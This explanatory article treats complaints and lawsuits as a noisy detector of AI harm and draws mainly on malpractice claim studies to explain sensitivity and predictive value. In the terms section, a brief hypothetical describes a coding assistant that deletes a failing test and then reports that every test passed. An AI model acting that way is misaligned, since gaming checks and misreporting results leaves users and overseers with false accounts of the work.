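# Complaints and lawsuits as a noisy detector of harm caused by AI

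## What it means to detect harm through complaints

People who believe an artificial intelligence (AI) system has harmed them can complain to the company that runs it, write to a regulator, report the event to a public database, or sue. Companies, regulators and researchers use these records as evidence of harm. They also draw conclusions from having hardly any records, but those are harder to defend.

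Complaints and lawsuits are a noisy detector of harm caused by AI. If few people sue or complain about a system, it may do little harm, or it may do a good deal of harm that its victims don't notice, blame on something else, or don't think worth the trouble of a complaint. Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. By matching hospital records to malpractice claims, they found that very few victims of negligence ever make a claim. As with any detector, we need to know how much harm complaints and lawsuits miss, and how often they point to harm that the AI actually caused.

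### Compensation, deterrence and detection

Nobody designed lawsuits to measure harm. Courts and commentators usually say that tort law, under which people sue those who have wrongfully injured them, serves to compensate victims and deter careless conduct. By that standard, a shortage of lawsuits is a failure, since careless doctors do not pay and their patients go uncompensated. *What Are We Reforming?* (Goldberg, 2006) disputes the standard, arguing that tort law gives victims the power to seek redress, which they may choose not to use. On this account, a low number of lawsuits is a sign of a broken system if patients do not sue because the hospital concealed the error, but not if patients with good cases know their rights and still do not sue because the infection healed or because they accept that doctors make mistakes.

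The concern here is detecting harm, which is a separate purpose from compensating victims. A patient who forgives an injury and a patient who is deceived about one both leave no record, so someone who relies on lawsuits to find out about harm will miss both injuries. Lawsuits can also detect harm well while compensating victims badly, as when a single suit reveals a dangerous defect but thousands of other victims receive nothing.

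### Terms

A claim is a demand for compensation for an alleged injury, whether or not a lawsuit follows. A complaint is any grievance expressed to a company, a regulator or the public that is not a claim, such as an angry email or a social media post. American lawyers also use "complaint" for the document that opens a lawsuit, which is called a "court filing" here.

An incident report records a harmful or nearly harmful event. Someone sends it to a collecting body, or the body compiles it. These bodies define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers supply mainly with news articles, accepts alleged harms and near harms, according to the definition quoted in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental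 body, separates AI incidents, which lead to harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly do so (*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, 2024). A near miss is therefore an incident for the database and a hazard for the OECD, so anyone comparing their totals has to allow for the difference.

Negligence is conduct that falls below the standard of care others may reasonably expect. When negligent medical care injures a patient, the injury is a negligent adverse event. A lot of negligence injures nobody, and many injuries, such as a known side effect of the correct drug, involve no negligence.

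Misaligned behaviour is conduct by an AI system that departs from what its developers or users intend, whether or not anyone is hurt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a wider definition that also includes the intentions of particular communities and of society. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test and then reports that every test passed is misaligned even if the user notices immediately. A screening tool that rejects exactly the job applicants its owner wanted to reject may harm them without being misaligned.

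What counts as a false positive depends on these distinctions. For example, a user might complain that a chatbot refused a request that the developer had designed it to refuse. The grievance is real, and a product manager may want to hear about it, but for an investigator looking for misaligned behaviour the complaint is a false positive.

### Finding cases, finding defects, measuring harm

A complaint channel may be needed for any of three purposes. It can identify individual cases, so that someone can help the person affected or correct a wrong decision. It can reveal a defect, so that engineers can fix the system for everyone. And it can measure how common the harm is, so that a regulator can compare two systems, or this year with last year.

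How well a complaint channel does one job is a poor guide to how well it does another. If only 5 of every 100 harmed people complain, the channel fails to help the other 95. Those 5 reports may still be enough to find the defect, provided somebody reads them together and recognises the common cause. But they can't be used to measure how many people were harmed until someone knows that they represent 100 people rather than 10 or 10,000.

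Public health officials have long made this distinction. In 2001, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance systems. The guidelines consider sensitivity at two levels, the proportion of cases a system detects and its ability to detect outbreaks. They list estimating the magnitude of a disease as a further use.

Institutions that collect complaints often design for one use of them and neglect the others. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has forwarded complaints about banks and lenders to the companies concerned, which must respond. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) cites this as an example of a system that emphasizes individual complaints over patterns across them. Health agencies pool reports about vaccines to find patterns, and what they learn can change vaccination guidelines,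 as Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) note in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*.

Lawsuits can likewise reveal a defect without reliably showing how common it is. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, argues that organisations can learn a good deal from being sued. Court filings may contain allegations that employees never passed up to their managers. During discovery, when the parties must hand over documents and give testimony, lawyers may find details that internal investigators did not look for. But Schwartz also calls the filing and outcome of lawsuits "a poor indicator of the frequency and severity of organizational misconduct", because very few harmed people sue and because damages depend on the severity of the injury, not the degree of wrongdoing. Courts may also take several years to resolve a case, as Schwartz (2012) points out in *What Police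 Learn from Lawsuits*, and by then the organisation may have changed the practice at issue.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose that 10,000 people use an AI system and that it harms 100 of them. Five of those 100 complain, and so do 20 users the system did not harm, perhaps because they misunderstood what it did or blamed it for something it didn't cause.

| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
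| Complained | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Did not complain | 95 | 9,880 | 9,975 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real harms that a channel detects. Here complaints detect 5 of 100 harms, so their sensitivity is 5 percent. When a channel depends on people coming forward, its sensitivity is the reporting rate, the probability that a harmed person reports the harm through that channel.

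The false positive rate is the share of unharmed users who complain anyway, here 20 out of 9,900, or about 0.2 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of complaints that concern real harm, here 5 out of 25, or 20 percent. The false positive rate can be low even when most complaints are false, because it is a fraction of all unharmed users rather than of all complaints. Here there are 99 unharmed users for every harmed one, so even a rate of 0.2 percent produces four false complaints for every true one.

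A detector that misses 95 percent of the harm and whose alarms are false four times out of five can still be useful, as its likelihood ratio shows. This ratio is how many times as likely a signal is when there is harm as when there is none. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* gives the standard formula for medical tests, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here that is 5 percent divided by 0.2 percent, or about 25. Before anyone complains, the odds that a given user has been harmed are 1 to 99. A complaint multiplies those odds by about 25, to roughly 1 to 4, which raises the probability of harm from 1 percent to 20 percent. An investigator who reads all 25 complaints will find five harmed users, but would have to examine about 500 users picked at random to find as many.

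The absence of a complaint is far less informative. Of the 9,975 users who did not complain, 95 suffered harm, so learning that a user has not complained lowers the probability of harm only from 1 percent to 0.95 percent. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm among the basic problems with raw incident counts. In the bottom row of the detector's results, that mistake would mean overlooking the 95 harmed users who did not complain.

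The positive predictive value also depends on how common the harm is, whereas sensitivity and specificity (the share of unharmed users who correctly produce no signal) are generally stable for a given test, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*. Suppose that the system harms 100 users out of 100,000 instead of 100 out of 10,000, and that harmed and unharmed users complain as readily as before. There are still 5 true complaints, but now about 202 false ones, so the positive predictive value drops from 20 percent to 2.4 percent. A complaints desk should therefore expect most of its alarms about rare and serious harms to be false. According to the CDC guidelines, staff then investigate people who are not cases, and may chase a "pseudo-outbreak" that the surveillance system itself produced.

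The invented table shows who was harmed, but in practice somebody has to find out by a method that does not depend on the complaints. Medical researchers call this a reference standard, a term that *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* prefers to the older "gold standard" because even the supposedly definitive test may be open to doubt. A company can estimate the positive predictive value by investigating the 25 complaints it already holds, but to estimate the sensitivity, it must learn about the 95 harmed users who never complained. Investigating the complaints more carefully will not reveal those users, so CDC points evaluators to outside sources such as medical records and disease registries.

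### What a raw count contains

Suppose that the company received 25 complaints last year and 50 this year. It might conclude that its system has become more dangerous. The conclusion does not follow, because a count of this kind mixes three quantities, which Mengesha and colleagues insist on separating. Exposure is the number of people, conversations or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. Harm per exposure is the share of them in which it did occur. The reporting rate is the probability that a harmed person comes forward. For true reports the relation is a simple product:

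true reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting rate

In the example, this gives 10,000 × 1 percent × 5 percent, or 5 true reports. False reports add to that total, and their number depends on exposure and the false positive rate. In the next table, only one factor changes at a time.

| Change | Users | Harmed users | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 | 25 |
| Twice as many users | 20,000 | 200 | 50 |
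| Everyone twice as ready to complain | 10,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Twice the harm per user | 10,000 | 200 | about 30 |

Suppose 1 percent of an AI product's users are harmed, and the product draws 25 complaints, 20 of them from unharmed users. The count would double to 50 if the number of users doubled, or if a news story made all users twice as likely to complain. If the danger to each user doubled instead, the count would rise only to about 30, because most complaints come from unharmed users. For greater danger alone to bring in 50 complaints, the share of harmed users would have to rise to about 6 percent.

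Dai and colleagues set out the algebra that connects reports to harm. In simplified form, let *c* be the number of complaints per user, *t* the probability that a harmed user complains, *f* the probability that an unharmed user complains, and *h* the share of users whom the system harms. Then *c* = *ht* + (1 − *h*)*f*, and solving for the harm gives

*h* = (*c* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

so long as harmed users are likelier to complain than unharmed ones. The difficulty lies in *t* and *f*, which the reports alone do not reveal. Twenty-five complaints from 10,000 users fit the original story, in which the system harms 100 people. They fit equally well with a harmless system about which 0.25 percent of users complain anyway. And if only 1 percent of harmed users and 0.05 percent of unharmed users complain, the same 25 complaints imply about 2,100 victims.

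Without further information, better statistics cannot separate how often harm occurs from how often people report it. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), which studies residents' reports of problems to their city, proves that the number of distinct incidents observed in a known period does not determine the reporting rate. Frequent incidents that people seldom report can produce the same number as rare incidents that people usually report.

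CDC observes that a system with low sensitivity can still be useful for monitoring trends, as long as its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. Heightened awareness of a problem or a new method of collecting reports can change that sensitivity, so investigators of apparent outbreaks often check for such changes before they look for a disease.

Data on exposure must also come from a separate source. Epidemiologists can often take their denominators from a census, but Mengesha and colleagues write that for most kinds of AI harm, figures on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public. The rate of harm also depends on the unit of exposure. If the same number of people hold ten times as many conversations with a chatbot as they did a year ago, and twice as many of them come to harm, the rate of harm per user has doubled while the rate per conversation has fallen by 80%.

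## Hospital records matched to malpractice claims

Hospital records can serve as the reference standard for malpractice claims. Staff keep them for every patient, including those who never learn that anything went wrong, so reviewers can look for victims who never filed a claim.

In the 1970s, reviewers in California read 20,864 hospital records and judged that negligence had injured about 0.8 percent of the patients, according to *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991). The economist Patricia Danzon then compared the estimated number of negligent injuries with the number of malpractice claims and found about ten injuries for every claim, according to *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000). Danzon had only totals, so her ratio could mean that one in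 ten victims of negligence filed a claim, or that none did and every claim came from someone else.

### How the matching works

The Harvard Medical Practice Study traced individual New York patients from their hospital records to malpractice claims files. The researchers drew 31,429 records at random from 51 hospitals to represent the 2.7 million patients who left the state's acute care hospitals in 1984. Nurses and records analysts looked for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating room, in each record they could locate, and passed about a quarter of the records to physicians.

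Two physicians read each of these records separately. They used a six-point scale to rate their confidence that medical care, rather than the illness, had injured the patient. An injury counted only if it prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. A physician who thought such an injury possible also scored the evidence of negligence. The researchers recorded an injury, or negligence, when the two scores averaged at least 4, which meant "more likely than not".

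Brennan and colleagues describe a patient who had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. The reviewers called this an adverse event without negligence, because the doctors had good reason to do the examination and did it properly. Another patient had rectal bleeding, and his doctor reassured him after a limited examination. Twenty-two months later he entered hospital with colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The reviewers called this a negligent adverse event, because a proper examination might have found the cancer while it was still curable.

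The last step is to look for the same patients among people who made claims. In Utah and Colorado, Studdert and colleagues used software to compare names (including names that sound alike), Social Security numbers, birth dates, hospitals and treatment dates. The software found 140 possible matches. Physicians then compared the details and kept the 18 in which the same person had made a claim about the same episode of care.

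Matching hospital records to claims identifies both the victims who never filed a claim and the claimants who were not victims. Other designs identify at most one of these groups. Researchers who start from claim files, as a later team did with 1,452 of them, can judge how many claims have merit, but they miss the victims who never claimed. Researchers who only review hospital records can count the victims but don't know which of them claimed. An AI company that wanted the same information as matching provides would have to ask experts to judge a random sample of its users' conversations, and only then look up which of those users had complained.

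### New York, 1984

The New York physicians found 1,278 adverse events and attributed 306 of them to negligence. The researchers based their rates on the 280 negligent events discovered during the sampled hospital stays. They estimated that the whole state had 27,179 negligent adverse events that year, about one for every hundred patients.

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) searched statewide claims data for the patients in the sample and found 47 claims among 30,195 records. Of the 280 patients who had an adverse event caused by negligence, 8 (2.9 percent) had made a claim. After weighting the sample to match the state's mix of patients, the researchers estimated the rate at 1.53 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 3.2 percent.

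The researchers also counted 3,570 claims statewide, or one for every 7.6 negligent adverse events. Localio and colleagues point out that this ratio, about 13 percent, overstates a victim's chance of making a claim, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients in whose care the reviewers had found no negligent injury. In the invented example of an AI system with 100 harmed users and 25 complaints, dividing complaints by harmed users would likewise give a reporting rate of 25 percent instead of 5.

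### Utah and Colorado, 1992

California and New York are populous states with many lawyers, and both studies took place when malpractice claims were surging. Studdert and colleagues repeated the exercise in two quieter states. They also set out how the four states compared:

| | California, mid-1970s | New York, 1984 | Utah, 1992 | Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent adverse events per 100 patients discharged | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
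| Negligent adverse events per claim | 10.0 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Claims per 100 physicians per year | 17.4 | 14.0 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

Doctors in California faced more than twice as many claims as doctors in Utah or Colorado. A regulator who judged safety by claims per doctor would have ranked California the most dangerous of the four states, even though its rate of negligent injury was, if anything, the lowest.

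In Utah and Colorado, the reviewers read 14,700 records and found 587 adverse events, 161 of them negligent. Insurers that wrote about 80 percent of malpractice policies in Utah and 90 percent in Colorado supplied their claims from 1992 through 1996. Eighteen patients in the sample had filed claims. The reviewers had found a negligent injury in four of these cases, an injury without negligence in another four, and no injury from medical care in the other ten. All four negligent cases came from Utah. In Colorado, the researchers found no claims by the 109 patients with negligent adverse events, but they found claims by ten other patients.

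The full table for the two states looks like this:

| | Negligent adverse event | No negligent adverse event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Did not claim | 157 | 14,525 | 14,682 |
| Total | 161 | 14,539 | 14,700 |

The sensitivity is 4 out of 161, or 2.5 percent. The positive predictive value is 4 out of 18, or 22 percent. The false positive rate is 14 out of 14,539, or just under 0.1 percent, because very few discharged patients make a claim. The likelihood ratio is about 26.

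As in the invented example, a claim is strong evidence of negligent harm even though most claims are wrong. A claim raises the probability that a patient suffered a negligent adverse event from 1.1 to 22 percent, while the absence of a claim lowers it only to 1.07 percent.

*Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* (Mello and Hemenway, 2004) compares malpractice claims to a screening test for a rare disease. Mello and Hemenway calculate from two large American studies that a patient who suffers a negligent injury is on average more than 20 times as likely to claim as one who does not. They add that a hospital can greatly reduce negligence and see only a small fall in claims. In the table above, preventing half of the negligent injuries would have removed about 2 of the 18 claims. An administrator who judged the effort by the number of claims would probably conclude that it had failed.

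The table also shows that claims in these states indicated negligence mostly because they indicated injury. Of the 587 patients injured by medical care, 8 claimed (1.4 percent), compared with 10 of the 14,113 without such an injury (0.07 percent), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 19. Among the injured patients, 2.5 percent of those whose care was negligent claimed, compared with 0.9 percent of those whose care was acceptable. That is a ratio of only 2.6, and with four claims in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

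The pattern was similar across medical specialties in New York. Neurosurgeons, heart and chest surgeons and vascular surgeons are sued more often than most doctors, according to Brennan and colleagues. Their patients suffered more adverse events, but the share caused by negligence was not significantly larger. The researchers concluded that these surgeons are sued more because their patients and procedures are riskier, not because they are less competent. But for someone trying to find harm, the number of negligent injuries per patient also matters. Multiplying the adverse event rate by the share due to negligence gives about 2.9 negligent injuries per hundred vascular surgery patients and 3.5 per hundred neurosurgery patients, compared with 1.0 for all patients. Lawsuits therefore pointed to specialties where negligence injured a larger share of patients, even though they were a poor guide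 to which doctors were careless.

### Who did not claim

If victims who made claims were like victims who did not, even a few claims would show who was being hurt. Studdert and colleagues tested whether the two groups were alike in Colorado, comparing the 109 patients who had negligent adverse events but made no claim with 256 people who had made claims about care in 1992.

The silent victims were 60 years old on average, compared with 41 for the claimants. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, covered 58 percent of them and 16 percent of the claimants. Their injuries were also milder, with 47 percent having a minor disability, compared with 18 percent of the claimants.

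These traits overlap, so the researchers used a regression to separate them. The results are odds ratios, where a ratio of 7 means the odds of being in the silent group were seven times those of the comparison group, with the other traits in the model held constant.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio for not claiming (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 75 or over | Aged 18 to 44 | 7.0 (1.7 to 29.6) |
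| Minor disability | Major disability | 6.3 (2.7 to 14.9) |
| Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) | Private insurance | 3.6 (1.4 to 9.0) |
| Medicare | Private insurance | 3.5 (1.3 to 9.6) |
| Low income | Middle income | 2.0 (0.9 to 4.2) |

The evidence about income itself is weak because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, and because the researchers inferred income from each patient's age and postal code. The Medicaid result is better evidence that poor patients were less likely to claim.

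The comparison is flawed because all the non-claimants in it had suffered a negligent injury, but nobody had checked whether the 256 claimants had, and many probably had not. The table therefore mixes the difference between victims and non-victims with the difference between people who claim and people who don't. Studdert and colleagues argue that this should make the groups look more alike than they are. When they compared the non-claimants with only the 144 claimants who had received money, the groups still differed in age, public insurance and minor disability.

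However, minor injuries do not explain most of the unfiled claims. The researchers estimate that 3.8 percent of victims whose negligent injuries caused significant or major disability filed claims, compared with 2.5 percent of all victims.

### Few claims and disputed judgments

The estimates in these studies depend on very few claims. For Utah and Colorado, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 4.9 percent for sensitivity and from about 8 to 44 percent for the positive predictive value. The usual approximation gives a range of about 9 to 78 for the likelihood ratio of 26. If the reviewers had accepted two of the claims they rejected, the positive predictive value would have risen from 22 to 33 percent.

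In *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, the legal scholar Tom Baker (2005) examines the New York figures. He accepts that most victims of negligence do not file claims, a finding that other researchers have confirmed with quite different methods. But he argues that the finding that most claims lack merit rests on "a small and precarious empirical base", and that the data are as likely to support the opposite conclusion.

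His argument depends on how the reviewers treated the 47 New York claims. They found no injury from medical care in 26 of them. Nurses and analysts screened out 12, and physicians rejected the other 14. At least 12 of the 26 claimants alleged that a doctor had failed to diagnose their illness, which is hard to detect from a hospital record. If a family doctor misses a cancer, the hospital may later treat it perfectly, and the record will describe good care of a very sick patient. Baker also notes that physicians were asked on the review form to reconsider a finding of negligence, but not a finding that there was none.

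In its report to the State of New York, which Baker quotes, the Harvard team identified 17 such doubtful cases. Reviewers had not counted them as negligent, but they might have been, because the claim alleged a missed diagnosis or the physicians had disagreed. Adding those 17 to the 8 clear cases would raise the positive predictive value from 17 percent to about 50 percent.

Even with all 17 added, only 25 of 297 victims would have claimed, so the sensitivity would still be only about 8 percent before weighting. In Utah and Colorado, if the reviewers were wrong about all 14 claims in which they found no negligence, then 18 of 175 victims claimed, or 10 percent. For half of the victims to have claimed, the reviewers would also have to have wrongly found negligence in some 139 of the 157 patients who did not claim. The finding that few victims claim is therefore much firmer than the finding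 that most claims are mistaken, which a dozen errors could overturn.

Richard Anderson, a cancer specialist who chaired the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, thinks the reviewers' judgments of negligence deserve little trust. In *An Epidemic of Medical Malpractice?* (1996), he objects that the researchers averaged two opinions even when the physicians disagreed, and that they did not match reviewers to the specialty of the care under review. He also points out that many of the injuries healed within a month or happened to patients who were already dying, so families had little reason to file a claim.

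His best evidence is a test that the researchers ran themselves. A second team reviewed 318 of the records again. Brennan and colleagues report these results for negligence:

| | Second review: negligence | Second review: no negligence |
|---|---|---|
| First review: negligence | 4 | 9 |
| First review: no negligence | 12 | 293 |

The two teams agreed about negligence in 297 of the 318 records, or 93 percent. But they found it so rarely that if they had assigned it at random at the same rates, they would still have agreed about 91 percent of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.24 for negligence, compared with 0.61 for whether an injury had occurred. Of the 25 records in which either team found negligence, both found it in only 4.

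In a related correction, Baker measures agreement only on records in which at least one team found an injury, because the teams judged negligence only after finding one. He counts 79 such records and calculates 73 percent agreement, but the published figures add up to 69 records and about 70 percent agreement.

However, the two teams found nearly the same number of negligent cases, 13 in one review and 16 in the other. That supports the estimate of how many patients suffer negligent injuries, unless both teams made the same mistakes. It gives much less support to a verdict on any single patient, which is what judging a claim requires. Random errors in these verdicts also tend to hide real differences between groups, as Brennan and colleagues observe, so claims may separate negligent from acceptable care better than they appear to in the tables.

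Some of Anderson's other points are weaker. He writes that at least one reviewer saw negligence in 58 percent of all adverse events, far more than the 27 percent in the final count, and takes the gap as a sign of disagreement. But Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991) describe the 58 percent as errors in management and say reviewers attributed nearly half of these to negligence. A doctor can make an error without falling below the expected standard. Anderson also considers the physician reviewers unreliable, yet he cites their failure to find negligence in most of the claims as proof that many doctors face baseless lawsuits.

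Studdert and colleagues cite a ten-year follow-up of the New York claims, in which the reviewers' judgments of negligence closely matched those of the insurers' experts in all but 3 of 46 cases. This is some evidence of the physician reviewers' skill, though insurers are hardly neutral judges of claims against the doctors they cover.

Reviews of hospital records probably miss some harm. When supervisors rechecked 1 percent of the New York records, they found that the first screening had caught 89 percent of those it should have. Hospital records also contain little about care in doctors' offices. Researchers found adverse events in 23.6 percent of 2,809 admissions to Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Adverse events occur in 24% of admissions, study suggests*, compared with 3.7 percent in New York in 1984. Changes in care and technology prevent a direct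 comparison, according to CRICO's *Three Experts on the SafeCare Study and Its Implications*. Still, if the older reviews missed negligent injuries among patients who did not file claims, the sensitivity of claims was below 2.5 percent.

### Birth injuries in Florida

A study of births in Florida gives a more favourable picture of the people who file claims. *Injury, Liability, and the Decision to File a Medical Malpractice Claim* (Sloan and Hsieh, 1995) combined a survey of 127 families who had sued over a birth injury with a survey of 963 women who had given birth in 1987. From the second survey, it used the 220 cases that ended in a stillbirth, an infant's death or a permanent injury. Two obstetricians, who did not know which families had sued, rated the hospital chart of each case where one was available.

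When both obstetricians judged the care negligent, the odds of a claim were about seven times as high as when neither did. When the raters disagreed or could not tell, the odds were about twice as high, but that difference could well be chance. Sloan and Hsieh conclude that claims correspond to negligence, though imperfectly, and that negligent doctors are more likely to face a claim than innocent ones.

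The Florida comparison is more demanding than the one behind the likelihood ratio of 26 because every family in the study had suffered a bad outcome. It therefore tested whether claims distinguish negligent care from bad luck. In Utah and Colorado, the corresponding factor was 2.6. The Florida result suggests that, at least for births, claims may distinguish negligence from bad luck better than the few matched hospital claims could show.

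The factor of seven is also not very precise, and is significant only at the 10 percent level. The researchers had no rating for 194 of the 347 cases because families did not give permission or hospitals did not supply the charts. Families who had sued were less likely to give permission. The study also cannot show what share of victims file claims, because the researchers selected 127 of the families for having sued.

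In the survey of mothers, none of the 220 bad outcomes had led to a claim, even though the state had one of the highest rates of malpractice claims in the country. Twenty-three of the families had talked to a lawyer about a claim, but none had retained one. Some of these outcomes no doubt involved no negligence, so the result doesn't measure how often negligent injuries lead to claims, but it makes it hard to believe that parents routinely sue whenever a birth goes wrong.

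Families who did not claim in Florida differed somewhat from those in Colorado. Income and education made no difference to whether a Florida family claimed. Families without health insurance were more likely to claim than those with private insurance, perhaps because they had to pay the medical bills. Black families appeared less likely to claim than white families. The Colorado pattern, in which patients who did not claim tended to be older and poorer, may therefore not hold for every kind of injury.

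### Outside the United States

American patients usually need a lawyer to make a malpractice claim, and must show that a doctor was at fault. Since 1974, patients in New Zealand have been able to apply to a government insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation, without hiring a lawyer or proving negligence. In 1998, an injury qualified if it resulted from a medical error or was a rare and severe consequence of proper treatment.

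Bismark, Brennan and colleagues (2006), in *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury*, matched the insurer's claims to a review of 6,579 hospital records from 1998. Reviewers had judged that 210 patients had injuries that qualified for compensation, but only 6 of them (2.9 percent) had claimed, almost the same share as in the American studies. Elderly and deprived patients were again less likely to claim, as were Māori and Pacific patients. The researchers regard the rate as a lower bound, because the insurer usually handled falls in hospital as ordinary accidents and because claims were unusually few that year. They also cite a review of a surgical department in Copenhagen, Denmark, which also has a no-fault system. It found 2 claims among 209 injuries that might have qualified.

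The New Zealand study also bears on Baker's criticism. It found 14 claims from patients in the sample, and the record reviewers thought that 6 of these qualified for compensation. The insurer, which usually had more information than the hospital record, accepted 10. The positive predictive value of the claims was therefore 43 percent by the reviewers' judgment and 71 percent by the insurer's. If the insurer was right, the reviewers had rejected four good claims, the kind of error that Baker suspects in New York. Using the insurer's decisions raised the sensitivity only from 2.9 to 4.8 percent.

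*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) matched 5,375 records from 14 Dutch hospitals to patients' informal and formal complaints, malpractice claims and incident reports by staff. Half or nearly half of the records in each hospital came from patients who had died, so the sample was sicker than hospital patients usually are. Reviewers had found 498 adverse events in the records, negligent or not. The four channels together had picked up 18 of them, or 3.6 percent. Patients' complaints and claims accounted for half of the 18, and only one event appeared in both a complaint and a staff report.

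The Dutch researchers give a positive predictive value of 4.6 percent and a specificity of 93.3 percent. Together with the sensitivity, that specificity implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which would make a report evidence that a patient had not been injured. This odd result arises because the researchers counted a report as a true alarm only if it concerned the injury that the reviewers had found. Of the 441 injured patients, 62 had some report or complaint on file, but only 16 had one about that injury. The researchers counted the other 46 as false alarms.

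Any report, whatever its subject, might help a hospital decide which records to examine. About 14 percent of injured patients had a report on file, compared with 6 percent of other patients. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.4, far below the American ratios for malpractice claims. Most of the Dutch reports came from staff, who also record near misses and departures from procedure that injure nobody.

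## Reviews of closed malpractice claims

Malpractice insurers keep a file on every claim. Researchers who start from these files can judge hundreds of claims, whereas the matched studies found only 18 in Utah and Colorado and 47 in New York. Because the files leave out patients who never made a claim, reviewing them gives a positive predictive value but not a sensitivity or a false positive rate.

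### What reviewers found in 1,452 files

For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues drew random samples totaling 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. The insurers covered about 33,000 physicians and 61 hospitals in four regions of the United States. The claims involved surgery, obstetrics, medication, or missed or delayed diagnosis, which make up about 80 percent of malpractice claims nationally.

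Physicians from the relevant specialties spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file. If they found an injury, they judged whether a medical error had caused it, using a six-point scale with a threshold of 4, much as in the New York study. An error meant failing to carry out a plan as intended or choosing the wrong plan.

In 37 claims (3 percent), the reviewers could not verify any injury. Of the injury claims they could judge, 889 involved an error and 515 (37 percent) did not. If claims without a verified injury also count as false alarms, the positive predictive value is 889 out of 1,441, or 62 percent.

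A second physician reviewed about a tenth of the files without knowing the first reviewer's judgment. Kappa for error was 0.63, with a wide confidence interval (0.12 to 0.74), compared with 0.24 for negligence in New York. The reviewers agreed most about surgery (0.80) and least about diagnosis (0.42).

### Why more of these claims held up

In the matched studies, only 17 percent of the New York claims and 22 percent of those in Utah and Colorado came from patients injured by negligence. The gap between those figures and 62 percent is too large for chance alone to explain, and much of it probably comes from the researchers' methods.

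The matched studies sampled hospital patients, but 43 percent of the claims in the 2006 sample concerned outpatient care, and hospital records contain little about that care. Teaching hospitals were overrepresented, and four out of five claims involved death or a significant or major disability. But severity probably doesn't explain the gap, because injuries were about equally serious in claims with and without errors.

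The contents of the files matter more, because a hospital record shows only what the staff wrote at the time, while a claim file can also hold sworn testimony, expert opinions and the hospital's own investigation. This material is most useful for missed diagnoses, the kind of claim that Baker suspected the New York reviewers of wrongly rejecting. With full claim files, reviewers found an error in 259 of 414 diagnosis claims, or 63 percent. This supports Baker's suspicion, though reviewers agreed least about diagnosis claims. A physician may also find an error more readily in a file that begins with an accusation than in an ordinary record.

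Reviewers in the 2006 study also looked for error rather than negligence. In New York, reviewers had found errors in 58 percent of adverse events but negligence in only 27 percent. If the same proportion held for the 889 error claims, about 410 would involve negligence, and the positive predictive value would drop to 29 percent. But Studdert and colleagues argue that error and negligence are so close that experts have trouble explaining the difference. They also cite a review of 1,004 anaesthesia claims that directly assessed whether care was substandard. It did not find substandard care in about 40 percent of the claims, close to the 37 percent without an error in the 2006 study. The choice of standard therefore probably explains less of the gap than the sampling and the richer files do.

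In earlier reviews, the share of claims judged to lack merit ranged from 40 to 80 percent. Many of these reviews were small or covered a single hospital, insurer or specialty, and some relied on the insurer's own view of whether it could defend the claim. The 2006 figure is the best of them, but it comes from five insurers and four kinds of claim.

### Payment as a second test

By the time a claim closes, lawyers and experts have usually examined it, and the claimant has either received money or not. Payment can therefore serve as a second test. These are the results for the 1,404 injury claims that reviewers could judge:

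| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 653 | 145 | 798 |
| Not paid | 236 | 370 | 606 |
| Total | 889 | 515 | 1,404 |

Claimants received money in 73 percent of the cases with an error and 28 percent of the cases without one, so payment has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 for error. Payment raises the probability of an error from 63 to 82 percent. Nonpayment lowers it only to 39 percent, so an analyst who dismissed every unpaid claim as a false alarm would miss 236 errors.

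Counting only paid claims reduces the share of false alarms but misses more of the harm. If payment had separated claims with merit from those without as well in Utah and Colorado as it did in the 2006 sample, counting only paid claims there would have raised the positive predictive value from 22 to about 43 percent and lowered the sensitivity from 2.5 to 1.8 percent. This estimate is rough because one study judged negligence and the other judged error.

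Claimants were also more likely to be paid when the evidence of an error was stronger. Payment went to 19 percent of claimants when reviewers saw little or no sign of an error, and to 84 percent when they were virtually certain of one. In close calls, the rates were 52 percent when reviewers leaned against finding an error and 61 percent when they leaned toward finding one, so some of the apparent mistakes in compensation were in cases that reviewers found hard to judge.

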